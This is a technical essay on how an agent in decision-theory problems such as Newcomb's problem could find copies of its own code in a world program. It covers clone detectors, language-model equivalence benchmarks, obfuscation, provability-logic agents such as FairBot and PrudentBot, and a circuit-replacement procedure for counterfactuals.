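EqMiner uses ten random inputs and tries each in up to 120 orders. To avoid comparing every pair of fragments, it compares each one with a single representative of each group.

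Jiang and Su could process about 2.8 million lines of the kernel, which produced 6.5 million fragments. They kept at most 100 random fragments from each function, which left 830,319. Running these took 189 hours on a computer cluster. After they removed overlapping fragments, 32,996 groups remained, covering about 624,000 lines.

Jiang checked how many of these matches looked different as text by comparing them with the results of Deckard, a tool that matches syntax and ignores differences in names and constants. Deckard missed 91 per cent of the fragments in EqMiner's groups. But this figure depends partly on which of several overlapping fragments the filter kept, and it fell to just under 58 per cent without the filter.

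False matches probably account for some of the difference too. When Jiang ran 1,913 of the grouped fragments on 100 new inputs, 28 per cent disagreed with their group's representative, and another 100 inputs raised this to 32 per cent. Most of these fragments still matched some other fragment, but an agent needs matches with one particular function, so the relevant error rate is the share that disagreed with the representative.

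In a smaller test on sorting functions, EqMiner put bubble sort, selection sort and the non-recursive versions of merge sort and quicksort in one group, although they are different algorithms. It missed the recursive versions because it replaces every function call with a random value, and heap sort because it counted a leftover variable as an output. When Jiang added a superficial statement to heap sort that used this variable, EqMiner grouped it with the others.

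Searching for an agent would require changing some of EqMiner's shortcuts. A function with 100 simple statements has 4,186 runs of at least ten statements, so a random sample of 100 runs has about a 2.4 per cent chance of including the one that is exactly the predictor. EqMiner also ignores anything shorter than ten statements, and a decision rule can easily be shorter than that.

### The attempt to repeat it in Java

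Deissenboeck and colleagues (2012), in *Challenges of the Dynamic Detection of Functionally Similar Code Fragments*, built a similar tool for Java and found far fewer matches. They searched five open-source programs with 252,554 lines in total. Taking every valid run of statements would have given 455,601 fragments, more than they could analyse, so they used two shorter lists:

| Fragments | Number | Matched another fragment |
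|---|---|---|
| Whole methods (Java's functions) | 9,877 | 153 |
| Methods and blocks between blank lines or comments | 67,797 | 294 |

They had removed copied code, which simpler tools can find, so the totals aren't directly comparable with those for Linux. Even so, the yield was low, and some of the matches in a sample were false.

The tool worked well on self-contained calculations. Given 109 student programs that all check whether an e-mail address is valid, it reported 105 matching fragments. In the five larger programs, only about 28 per cent of the fragments reached the comparison stage. The tool couldn't construct inputs for between 20 and 65 per cent of the methods, often because a method accepted any object of some abstract type and the tool couldn't determine which concrete object to create. Other fragments needed files, network connections or windows on a screen. Between 60 and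 87 per cent of fragments used data types specific to their own project, so they could not match code from another project.

Random inputs also failed to reveal differences between functions. For example, one function removes spaces from the ends of a text and another replaces unusual characters with codes. They looked equivalent because both return an ordinary word unchanged.

An agent has an advantage here because it knows what its own observations look like and can generate realistic ones, but it still has to convert them into the form the candidate expects. Deissenboeck and colleagues also suspect that identical behaviour is too strict a criterion, since programs that do the same job often differ in special cases and error handling. For example, a predictor that crashes on malformed observations may still predict the agent correctly in the case that matters.

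### What a similarity score means

A predictor may exist only as machine code, without function names or types. Security analysts use binary similarity tools to find known code in such programs, such as a faulty library inside a router. Many of these tools describe each function by a list of numbers, for example counts of its instructions or the output of a neural network, and give a high score to functions whose lists are close together. Others run each function directly on random data and compare the results, which lets them test functions that an ordinary run of the program might never call.

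A high similarity score can be good evidence that two functions came from the same source code, but it doesn't show that they compute the same thing. Deckard, which works on source code, has the same limitation. It matches `if (input < 10) output = 10` with `if (input < 100) output = 100` because only the constants differ. More than 36 per cent of the fragments that Deckard matched in the kernel were missing from EqMiner's groups. A low score doesn't rule out a copy either, because two functions can do the same job with little code in common, as bubble sort and quicksort do.

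Similarity scores also become less useful as the number of candidates grows. Suppose each wrong candidate independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring higher than the true copy. The copy then ranks first about 91 per cent of the time among 100 candidates, but almost never among 10,000. The scores seem best for deciding which candidates an exact checker should examine first. The agent should not discard low-scoring candidates unless it can accept missing a copy.

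### Asking a language model

Language models can compare programs without a formal translation, and they can recognise that two very different pieces of code solve the same problem. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right on 78.0 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The best result by any model varied a lot with the kind of change:

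| How the equivalent programs differ | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Variables renamed (Python) | 91.5% |
| Machine instructions heavily optimised (x86-64 assembly) | 84.5% |
| Different solutions to one problem (Python) | 84.2% |
| Unused code removed (C) | 68.8% |
| Loops and memory use reorganised (graphics processors) | 62.3% |

The models tended to classify heavily restructured programs as different. On the programs for graphics processors, o3-mini correctly classified only 27.5 per cent of the equivalent pairs, but 90.5 per cent of the non-equivalent pairs. For an agent in Newcomb's problem, missing a copy is worse than mistaking a different program for one.

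More recent results look much better on easy material. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) made one to five small automatic edits to short Python programs, and the model Qwen3-235B judged 99.69 per cent of the pairs correctly. But models that give correct verdicts don't always identify the change responsible. Mistral-Small-24B got 94.71 per cent of the verdicts right, but it identified the responsible edit only 54.44 per cent of the time when an edit had changed the program's behaviour.

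Independently written programs are harder to match. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on programming contest solutions in C++, Java and Python. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model in the main test, recognised 81 to 85 per cent of equivalent pairs written in different languages and rejected 87 to 93 per cent of non-equivalent ones. Comparing programs in different languages was only slightly harder than comparing programs in the same language, which is encouraging for the case Soares and Fallenstein imagined, where the opponent is written in a different language.

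The difficulty of the problem mattered more. On the easiest contest problems, o4-mini recognised 83.0 per cent of equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted 5.5 per cent of non-equivalent pairs as equivalent. On the hardest, it recognised 54.2 per cent and wrongly accepted 33.3 per cent. It also changed its answer between identical runs on 18 per cent of 900 pairs.

Sun and colleagues then gave two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, 81 pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly got wrong. Both newer models solved 19 of them, and all three models failed on 24. These figures don't measure the newer models' overall accuracy, because o4-mini's mistakes determined which pairs they saw. The answer key counts two solutions as equivalent if both pass the contest's tests, and problems with the key caused 17 of the 72 apparent errors that Sun and colleagues analysed by hand.

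None of these benchmarks gives an overall accuracy for the strongest models of 2026, which may do considerably better. But even a small error rate is a problem when there are many candidates. If a model wrongly accepted 5.5 per cent of the 500,500 runs in a 1,000-statement program, it would report about 27,500 false copies. The real number should be lower, because most runs would be easier to reject than a failed solution to the same problem. Models seem more useful for proposing matches and writing proofs that a proof assistant checks, as in the tool Trivet.

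### Copies that someone has hidden on purpose

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. A strong version, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no fast algorithm can tell which one the obfuscator started from. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2020 how to build such an obfuscator, assuming that several well-studied cryptographic problems are hard. The known constructions are far too slow for everyday use.

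If a predictor's programmer obfuscates the agent's code in this way, nobody can efficiently distinguish the result from an obfuscated version of any other program of the same size that computes the same function. The agent's algorithm and intermediate results therefore leave no trace that slicing, sweeping or similarity scores could detect. The obfuscated program still accepts observations and returns actions, so anyone who has isolated it can run it and compare its actions with the agent's.

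Proving that it is a copy is much harder. Consider a program that differs from the agent on one secret observation s:

```
def almost(observation):
    if f(observation) == target:
        return different_action(observation)
    return agent(observation)
```

Here f is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and it never gives two observations the same result. The programmer sets `target` to f(s) and adds useless gates to the agent's circuit so both programs are the same size.

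No fast algorithm can tell the obfuscated agent from the obfuscated `almost`, because such an algorithm could also be used to find s. One could write a program that acts like `almost` on observations below some number and like the agent on all others, obfuscate it, and check whether the algorithm classifies it as `almost` or as the agent. The result would show whether s is below that number. With 256-bit observations, about 256 reliable results would locate s exactly, and so reverse f.

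A sound checker never accepts `almost`, because `almost` isn't a copy of the agent. If the checker is also fast, it must fail to recognise the obfuscated agent nearly every time, since otherwise anyone could use its verdicts to tell the two apart. Better heuristics can't fix this. The programmer could publish the original code and the random numbers that the obfuscator used, so that others could repeat the obfuscation and compare the results, but a programmer who wants to hide a copy won't do that.

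Encryption can remove even the visible output. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In this toy example, the agent's action is x ^ y (1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1), and k1 and k2 are random secret bits:

```
a = x ^ k1
b = y ^ k2
c = a ^ b
```

The value c equals the agent's action if k1 and k2 are the same, and is the opposite if they differ. Someone who sees only c learns nothing about the action, but can recover it as c ^ k1 ^ k2 if given the keys. This scheme handles only one kind of gate. Craig Gentry published the first scheme for arbitrary circuits in 2009, and a predictor could use such a scheme to run the whole agent.

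If the world program decrypts the prediction before filling the box, the code from encryption to decryption is an ordinary copy, and a search could find it by running it. But the program could instead fill the box and add up the winnings in encrypted form, and decrypt only the total. The agent's output then never appears unencrypted inside the predictor, so a search that compares intermediate values with the agent's actions finds nothing, even if it runs every fragment. To replace the prediction, the agent would have to find where the encrypted action appears and insert a different action encrypted in the same way.

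A world program that prints its total unencrypted must contain a way to decrypt it. Someone who extracted the key could decrypt every intermediate value and search those instead. But the key isn't labeled, and the programmer could obfuscate the code that uses it.

### What matching test results can certify

A series of matching tests proves only that two programs agree on the inputs tried. Jiang gives an example of two conditions that random testing is very unlikely to separate. As complete functions, they could look like this:

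```
def first(x):                        def second(x):
    return 1 if x < 23456 else 2         return 1 if x < 23457 else 2
```

The functions agree on every whole number except 23,456, where `first` returns 2 and `second` returns 1. If x is a random 32-bit number, a million tests have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including 23,456. EqMiner would never find the difference, because it limits its random values to the range from −127 to 128. A tool that also reads the conditions could choose 23,456, but reading a condition like the one in `almost` doesn't help, because finding the right input there means reversing f.

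If two programs agree on n random inputs, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that they differ on less than about 3/n of all inputs. After 3,000 matching tests the limit is 0.1 per cent, so programs that take 32-bit inputs could still differ on more than four million of them.

The guarantee is much stronger for polynomials, and Jiang and Su got the idea for EqMiner from this case. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree on at most 1 in 100,000 random inputs if each variable is drawn from a million values, so two tests have at most a 1 in 10 billion chance of missing the difference. Programs have no such limit, because a single `if` can make two of them differ on one input and agree on all the others.

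Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem runs `first`, the predictor runs `second`, and both observe 23,456. The predictor expects the agent to take one box, so it fills that box. The agent takes both and collects 1,001,000. If the agent had concluded from a million matching tests that `second` was a copy of `first`, it would have replaced both programs with 2 and calculated that taking both boxes yields 1,000.

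## Can a decidable logic do the work of an equivalence test?

Matching test results can't prove that a program is a copy, but an agent may not need to test for sameness if it can prove how the other program will act. This idea comes from game theory research on programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's code. The earliest of these programs only compared their own code with the other program's.

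### Cooperating with an identical text

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, treats a program both as a set of instructions and as a file that other programs can read. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and returns an action. This one cooperates only with its own text:

```
def clique(opponent):
    if opponent == MY_SOURCE:
        return "cooperate"
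    return "defect"
```

`MY_SOURCE` stands for the program's own text, which it can reconstruct by a standard trick called quining. If both players submit `clique`, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submitted anything else would face defection and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

If one player renames `opponent` to `other`, the texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each player gets 1. J. V. Howard, who proposed such programs in 1988, pointed out that adding spaces is enough to break the match (reported in van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, *Program equilibrium*, 2013). *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of an added comment.

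An exact test for extensional equivalence would not match these two programs either, because each cooperates with a different text and so they compute different functions. Text comparison also misses true copies. A program that stores the original text of `clique` as a constant and cooperates only with that text computes the same function as `clique`, but `clique` defects against it because their texts differ.

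Van der Hoek and colleagues considered comparing the programs' meanings instead of their text, but this is undecidable in general. A program could also simulate its opponent. Two programs that always simulate each other never finish, but a program can avoid this by sometimes acting without a simulation. Even so, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that simulation can't achieve everything text comparison can unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

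### Acting on a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that act on proofs about each other. The simplest is FairBot, which cooperates if Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. PA is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and it can describe programs because their texts can be coded as numbers. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so no opponent can exploit it.

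When two FairBots meet, each looks for a proof about the other, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Löb's theorem settles which one occurs. It states that if PA proves "if S is provable, then S is true", then PA proves S. PA therefore proves this conditional only for statements that it can also prove.

Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If S is provable, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and S is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves S, and both programs cooperate.

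The argument uses only the rule that each program follows, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages, and even for some that use different axioms. But the outcome depends on which action requires a proof. If each program defected when it found a proof that the other defects, and cooperated otherwise, the same argument would show that both defect.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues improve on it with PrudentBot, which cooperates if both of these conditions hold:

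- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to recognise FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates, but if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates.

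FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, which means that their actions depend only on which statements about their opponent are provable. These statements may concern only how the opponent acts towards the agent itself and towards a fixed list of simpler modal agents. One can write a modal agent's rule for choosing its action in Gödel-Löb provability logic (GL), whose formulas are built from letters for unknown statements, "and", "or", "not" and an operator that means "PA proves".

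### One match on a chain of worlds

We can find out how two modal agents act by evaluating their rules on a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, without searching for proofs. At each world, "PA proves S" counts as true if S is true at every lower world, and "PA+1 proves S" counts as true if S is true at every lower world except possibly world 0. PA actually proves a statement if the statement is true at every world, and a statement is actually true if it is true at every world from some point on.

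World 0 has no worlds below it, so every claim of provability is true there. It represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent, which PA cannot rule out by itself.

The match between PrudentBot and FairBot goes like this:

1. At world 0, everything is provable, so both cooperate. FairBot even cooperates with DefectBot.
2. At world 1, FairBot cooperates because PrudentBot did so at world 0. PrudentBot's first condition holds for the same reason, and its second has no world to check, so it cooperates too. FairBot now defects against DefectBot, which defected at world 0.
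3. At world 2, both have cooperated with each other at every lower world. PrudentBot's second condition requires FairBot to defect against DefectBot at world 1, which it did. Both cooperate again.
4. Nothing changes at higher worlds, so both programs really do cooperate.

The same method shows how PrudentBot treats CooperateBot:

| Statement | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
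| FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | true | false | false | false |
| FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot | true | true | true | true |
| PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot | true | true | true | true |
| PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot | true | true | false | false |

At world 2, PrudentBot's second condition fails because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 1. This test against a third program is essential. Barasz and colleagues prove that any modal agent that provably cooperates with FairBot, and considers only how its opponent acts towards it, must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

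### Why the outcome is decidable, and what it costs

Taken literally, FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs, and against DefectBot the search would never end. The chain of worlds gives the answer after a few steps because a claim of provability can change only once. It starts out true and becomes false at every world above the first one where its statement fails. A match that involves k such claims therefore has at most k changes. Once all the claims have the same truth values at two neighbouring worlds, they stay the same at every higher world, so the result is final by world k.

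Each claim depends only on lower worlds, so every match also has exactly one outcome. If programs may refer directly to each other's actions, a match can have more than one consistent outcome, or none. For example, "cooperate if the other does" has two when it plays itself, and none when it plays "cooperate if the other doesn't". Van der Hoek and colleagues allow such conditions in strategies written as decision trees, and find that checking whether a consistent outcome exists is NP-complete.

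Evaluating a match on the chain takes time polynomial in the size of the agents' rules. General questions in GL can be harder, because their letters may stand for unknown statements. *A primer on provability logic* describes provability in GL as decidable but PSPACE-complete. It adds that a program for matches between modal agents was fast enough to check Barasz and colleagues' examples.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply here, because the method starts from the agents' rules in GL, not from arbitrary code.

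### Recognising copies without looking for them

Barasz and colleagues call two agents behaviourally equivalent if, for every opponent, PA proves that both take the same action against it. They show that modal agents treat behaviourally equivalent opponents alike, because if PA proves two statements equivalent, one can replace the other anywhere in a GL formula, including inside "PA proves".

For example, JustBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with *FairBot*. JustBot stores FairBot's text as a constant and FairBot has to reconstruct its own, but both check the same condition. Every modal agent therefore treats JustBot exactly as it treats FairBot, without comparing their texts or searching for a match. An opponent outside this class that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text will defect against JustBot, which cooperates and gets nothing.

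People can overlook such equivalences. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* presents an apparently different FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its own provable cooperation would imply its opponent's cooperation. *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that this rule is equivalent to the original. A decision procedure for GL can verify this, even when a propositional variable stands for the opponent's action.

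FairBot cooperates with any opponent that provably cooperates with it, whether or not that opponent is a copy. It therefore also cooperates with PrudentBot, which computes a different function.

### Choosing an action by proof

Soares and Fallenstein use proofs to choose actions in any world program. Their algorithm takes the possible outcomes from best to worst:

```
def agent():
    for outcome in OUTCOMES:
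        for action in ACTIONS:
            if proves("agent() == action implies world() == outcome"):
                return action
    return ACTIONS[0]
```

In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical program, the algorithm first looks for an action that implies a payoff of 3 and finds none. It then finds a proof that cooperating implies a payoff of 2, so it cooperates. This proof has to establish that the opponent will take the same action, so it serves to locate the copy.

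The difficulty is in `proves`, because a program that checks all possible proofs one by one will find a proof if one exists but will otherwise run forever. The algorithm must rule out the best outcome before it can consider the next, so it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers every halting question. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they are defining the best action, not proposing a practical program. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to translate some of these problems into GL, where the chain of worlds replaces the oracle.

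Newcomb's problem with `agent2()` is one of them, provided that PA proves that `agent2()` and `agent()` return the same number. The two programs then agree at every world. Suppose the algorithm tries action 1 (the closed box only) before action 2 (both boxes):

| World | Implication that counts as proved | Action | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 implies 1,001,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2 implies 1,001,000 | 2 | 1,000 |
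| 2 | 1 implies 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 and above | 1 implies 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

At world 1, "2 implies 1,001,000" counts as proved only because the agent doesn't take action 2 at world 0, and a false assumption implies anything. At world 2 it no longer counts as proved, because action 2 earned only 1,000 at world 1. The agent settles on the closed box and collects $1,000,000 without comparing `agent()` with `agent2()`.

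The method also avoids a harmful false match with the unrelated predictor `return 2`. On the chain, the agent settles on taking both boxes, so it returns the same number as the predictor, and an exact equivalence test would classify the predictor as a copy. But the two programs differ at world 0, so PA does not prove them equal. Here provable equivalence is a better recognition rule than extensional equivalence because it excludes a coincidental match.

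### When proofs mislead the agent

Implications with a false assumption can cause mistakes if the algorithm evaluates someone else's options. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, an agent's code always returns `Low`, which gives outcome 1, while `Med` would give 2 and `High` would give 3. PA proves that this agent doesn't choose `Med`, so it also proves that choosing `Med` implies outcome 3. If the algorithm considers `Med` before `High`, it wrongly recommends `Med`.

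The mistake can't happen when the algorithm evaluates its own options. If PA proved that the algorithm doesn't take some action, it would also prove that this action implies the best outcome. The algorithm would then take either that action, which contradicts the proof, or an earlier action that also provably implies the best outcome. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* notes that false implications may remain provable, but they never lead the agent to a worse outcome than it could have proved for another action.

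The best provable outcome can still be poor. Soares and Fallenstein warn that PA may be too weak if other programs are also searching for proofs about the agent. One example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the closed box only if PA proves that the agent will take it alone. From world 4 of the chain onwards, no action provably implies any outcome, so the agent returns its first action by default. If that action is taking the closed box alone, the agent finds the box empty, because PA didn't prove that it would do this.

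### What the restriction gives up

GL represents whether a proof exists, not how long it takes to find, so modal agents have no running time and a predictor that finishes in a second is indistinguishable from one that would need a billion years. Barasz and colleagues describe a finite FairBot that checks only proofs up to some length N, and two of these cooperate if N is large enough. But Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that even the finite versions might need intractably long computations.

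GL can't be used to reason about numbers either. Its letters stand for whole statements, such as "the agent takes both boxes", so a problem with four possible payoffs needs four separate statements. An agent that bids g·i + 3 in auction number i can't be described this way if g and i can be any whole numbers. PA can prove by induction that the two versions of addition in System T always agree, but in GL they are just two unrelated letters unless someone supplies that fact.

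Ordinary code has to be translated into formulas first. In *From halting oracles to modal logic*, a person reads the source code of the agent and the world program, writes a formula for each, and shows that PA proves the formulas correct. The formulas can be long, because the general recipe for an agent goes through every subset of the possible implications between actions and outcomes. Two actions and four outcomes give 2^8 = 256 subsets. A more serious problem is that if the world program contains a predictor in unfamiliar code, someone must work out what the predictor computes before writing its formula, which is the problem the agent needed to solve.

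Without the restriction, an agent can still search for PA proofs that its code and another program are equivalent. The search eventually confirms every provable match, so provable equivalence is semi-decidable. The program P from the proof of Rice's theorem shows that it is not decidable. If the agent returns one fixed action and PA proves only true statements, a PA proof that P matches the agent exists if and only if the machine M inside P halts. A test for provable equivalence that always halted would therefore solve the halting problem.

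## How would located copies be turned into an action counterfactual?

Once the agent has located its copies, it has to replace them and run the edited world program. If the world program has a step limit and observations have a fixed length, existing tools can do all three steps. The procedure below combines parts of circuit checkers and program analysers, and is not a published decision theory.

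### The procedure for a finite world

1. Unroll the agent and the world program into circuits.
2. Disconnect the wires that carry the observation into the agent from whatever produces it, and treat them as free inputs. Do the same for every candidate with observation wires of its own.
3. Search for every point that computes the agent function of its free inputs, or the exact opposite of that function.
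4. Cut each matching point, so that later gates no longer receive its value.
5. In its place, connect a small circuit that computes the policy under consideration from the same observation wires. Add an inverter if the point computed the opposite.
6. Reconnect the observation wires to their sources, run the edited circuit and record the winnings.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 for each policy, and choose the one with the highest winnings.

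SAT sweeping can do step 3 for copies that share the agent's observation wires. For copies with other inputs, step 3 requires the methods engineers use on unlabelled chips. With more than two actions, the agent has several output bits, and a copy has to match all of them.

The procedure would fill a gap in Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) states the theory formally. The agent has a "mathematical intuition" M, which takes an input X, a possible output Y and a possible history E of the world programs, and returns the probability that E would happen if the agent returned Y on input X. The agent then picks the Y with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of M(X, Y, E) · U(E) over all histories. McAllister points out that Dai doesn't explain how M works. In a deterministic finite world, M could give probability 1 to the history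 of the edited circuit and 0 to every other history, which reduces the sum to the utility of that one history.

Functional decision theory has a similar gap. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that makes a false logical sentence true and adjusts everything that depends on it. They don't know how to define one, so they give their agent a graph of the dependencies as an input. The located copies would supply the arrows in that graph from the agent's decision function to the places that compute it.

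### Newcomb's problem at observation 11

In the sweeping example, the agent computes x AND y, the predictor computes NOT(NOT x OR NOT y), and an output of 1 means taking both boxes. If a is the agent's output and p the predictor's, the rest of the world circuit computes

winnings = 1,000,000 × (1 − p) + 1,000 × a

At observation 11, both a and p are 1, so the agent in fact takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Replacement gives these results:

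| Points replaced | Insert 0 (closed box only) | Insert 1 (both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent only | 0 | 1,000 |
| Agent and predictor | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

In the first row the predictor still computes 1 from the observation, so the closed box stays empty whatever the agent does. The sweep matches the predictor with the agent, so the procedure uses the second row and recommends taking only the closed box.

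Replacement works even though the agent in fact takes both boxes and whoever runs the procedure knows this. An agent that chooses by searching for proofs needs a safeguard that replacement doesn't, because a proof that it won't take some action lets it prove anything about what that action would earn. In the comments on *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov describes a rule that prevents this, under which the agent immediately takes any action that it proves it won't take.

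The inverter is one of two details of the procedure that are easy to get wrong. Suppose the world fills the box according to the mirrored copy, which outputs 1 for taking only the closed box. Without the inverter, the edited circuit would pay 0 for taking one box and 1,001,000 for taking both.

The other is the order of steps 2, 3 and 6. The observation has to stay free during the search, even if the agent already knows that it is 11. At 11, the unrelated gate x OR y also outputs 1, so a search restricted to that observation would count it as a copy. Suppose this gate triggers a prize of $2,000,000 that has nothing to do with the agent:

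| Search | Closed box only | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Observation left free | 3,000,000 | 2,001,000 |
| Observation fixed at 11 | 1,000,000 | 2,001,000 |

In the second row, taking one box seems to forfeit the prize, so the agent would take both boxes and lose $999,000.

The procedure can also handle some unreliable predictors. Suppose a random bit flips the predictor's answer 1 per cent of the time. The point just before the flip is still a match, though the final answer isn't. Replacing that point makes taking one box worth 990,000 on average and taking both worth 11,000, the same values Yudkowsky and Soares calculate for a predictor with 99 per cent accuracy. This works because the error comes after an exact copy. If the predictor used a slightly wrong model of the agent instead, there might be no matching point to replace.

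### Inserting an action or a policy

In that circuit, the agent and the predictor receive the same observation, so inserting a fixed action is enough. This doesn't work if the copies receive different observations.

*“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* describes a game in which somebody duplicates an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing otherwise. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a game that rewards agreement. The agent sees how a coin lands, then asks for $10 or $20. Somebody simulates what the agent would have asked for if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two requests differ.

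Both games have two possible observations and two actions, and therefore four policies:

| Numbered copies: choices of 1 and 2 | Each gets | Coin: answers to heads and tails | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | $0 | $10, $10 | $10 |
| B, B | $0 | $20, $20 | $20 |
| A, B | $10 | $10, $20 | $0 |
| B, A | $10 | $20, $10 | $0 |

Inserting one fixed action into every copy covers only the first two rows. Those rows happen to include the best policy for the coin, but with the numbered copies both actions appear to be worth nothing.

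The agent could instead replace only the copies that see what it sees. It would then have to assume something about what the other copies do. If it assumes that its simulated counterpart asks for $10, it should ask for $10 too, and a counterpart that makes the same assumption will do the same. Both are then right about each other, but they get $10 when they could have had $20. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, this can happen with Dai's original theory, depending on the agent's prior beliefs.

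Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, chooses a whole policy. McAllister writes its mathematical intuition as M(f, E), where f is a policy. The agent finds the best policy without looking at its input, then looks up what that policy prescribes for the input. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to choose policies, although doing so makes no difference to the problems in their paper. In the game with numbered copies, two policies tie for best, so both copies need the same tie-breaking rule, such as taking the policy that comes first in a fixed list.

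A copy may also sit in a part of the world that the agent never sees. Dai gives such a program in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent starts with $100. If a coin lands heads, someone asks the agent for the money. If it lands tails, a predictor works out whether the agent would have paid after heads, and rewards it if so. With a fair coin and a $10,000 reward, a policy of paying leaves the agent with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. But an agent that has seen heads and runs only that branch compares $0 with $100 and refuses. Equivalence checking finds the copy in the tails branch but doesn't settle whether the agent should still count that branch after seeing heads, as updateless theories do.

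There are far more policies than actions. With two actions and observations of n bits, there are 2^(2^n) policies, which is 16 for two bits and about 1.8 × 10^19 for six. Most of them differ only on observations that no copy ever receives. In a deterministic world with k copies, the policy is used at most k times in one run. The agent can therefore start a run without choosing a policy, and try both actions whenever a copy receives a new observation. This takes at most 2^k runs, so three copies need at most eight, however long the observations are.

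### The cut as an intervention on a program

Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* defines a similar operation for programs in general. An intervention turns a program T into a new program I(T), which starts by setting selected variables to chosen values. Whenever T would write to one of these variables, I(T) carries out the same step but leaves the value unchanged. I(T) updates all other variables according to T's instructions.

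The definition doesn't specify which variables to select. In `world2()`, where the predictor runs `agent2()`, holding only the agent's choice fixed reproduces the causal decision theorist's calculation, while holding both the choice and the prediction fixed gives the replacement counterfactual. Icard's framework allows either, and the copies we find determine which set to use.

Icard's variables stay fixed throughout the run, whereas a cut changes a value at one point of the unrolled circuit. One of his examples shows that this can matter. Bea and Cam would each help Alf if he were in trouble, unless the other was already on the way:

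```
if A == 1 and C == 0: D = 1
if A == 1 and B == 0: E = 1
B = D
C = E
```

A means that Alf is in trouble. D and E mean that Bea and Cam, respectively, intend to help, and B and C mean that they go. All the variables start at 0. If an intervention sets only A to 1, Bea and Cam both go. If it sets both A and B to 1, Cam stays at home, because B is already 1 when the second line runs. So holding B at the value it would have reached anyway changes C. In the unrolled circuit, B at the start and B at the end are separate points, and cutting only the later one leaves C at 1.

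The cut seems better suited to replacing copies, because a copy's action shouldn't have effects before the copy has run. It also allows a check, since putting the agent's own function into every cut point must leave the output unchanged for every observation. If the output changes, one of the matches was wrong or an inverter was left out.

An intervention in Icard's sense assigns constants, so it can insert an action directly but not a policy. To insert a policy, one can rewrite each copy as a lookup in a shared table with one variable for each possible observation. Holding every entry fixed then inserts the same policy into every copy.

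Icard also proves that whether one variable directly influences another is semi-decidable but not decidable for arbitrary programs. The proof uses a program that runs some machine on the value of X1 and writes the result to X2. Deciding whether X1 influences X2 would then mean deciding whether the machine computes a constant function, which no algorithm can do in general. In a finite circuit the question is decidable, and a SAT solver can often answer it. An agent could therefore ignore any copy or unsettled candidate that cannot influence its winnings.

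### What the result guarantees

If the agent's decision affects the outcome only through the located copies, the edited circuit gives exactly the utility that an agent would receive if it were built with the inserted policy and copied in the same places.

We can see why by comparing the edited circuit, gate by gate from the inputs to the winnings, with a second world built from the same design, except that every copy of the agent computes the inserted policy instead of the agent function. The two are identical up to the first copy, so that copy receives the same observation in both and returns the same action. The gates after it then receive the same values, and so does the next copy. The same reasoning applies to the remaining gates and copies, even if earlier copies influence what later ones observe.

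The condition is necessary because the edit leaves everything else in the first world unchanged, including anything that depends on the agent's decision and so would be different in the second world. The condition fails if the search misses a copy. It also fails if the world responds to how long the agent takes, as in a puzzle from *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, or destroys any machine running a particular algorithm, as a commenter imagines in *Identity and quining in UDT*.

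The guarantee describes a different agent in the same position, and such an agent could exist, so nobody has to suppose anything impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant of their theory, in which the agent asks what it would earn if it used another decision function. They reply that the agent would still need to know which parts of the world predict it, because it would have to imagine every predictor of its real function predicting the new one instead.

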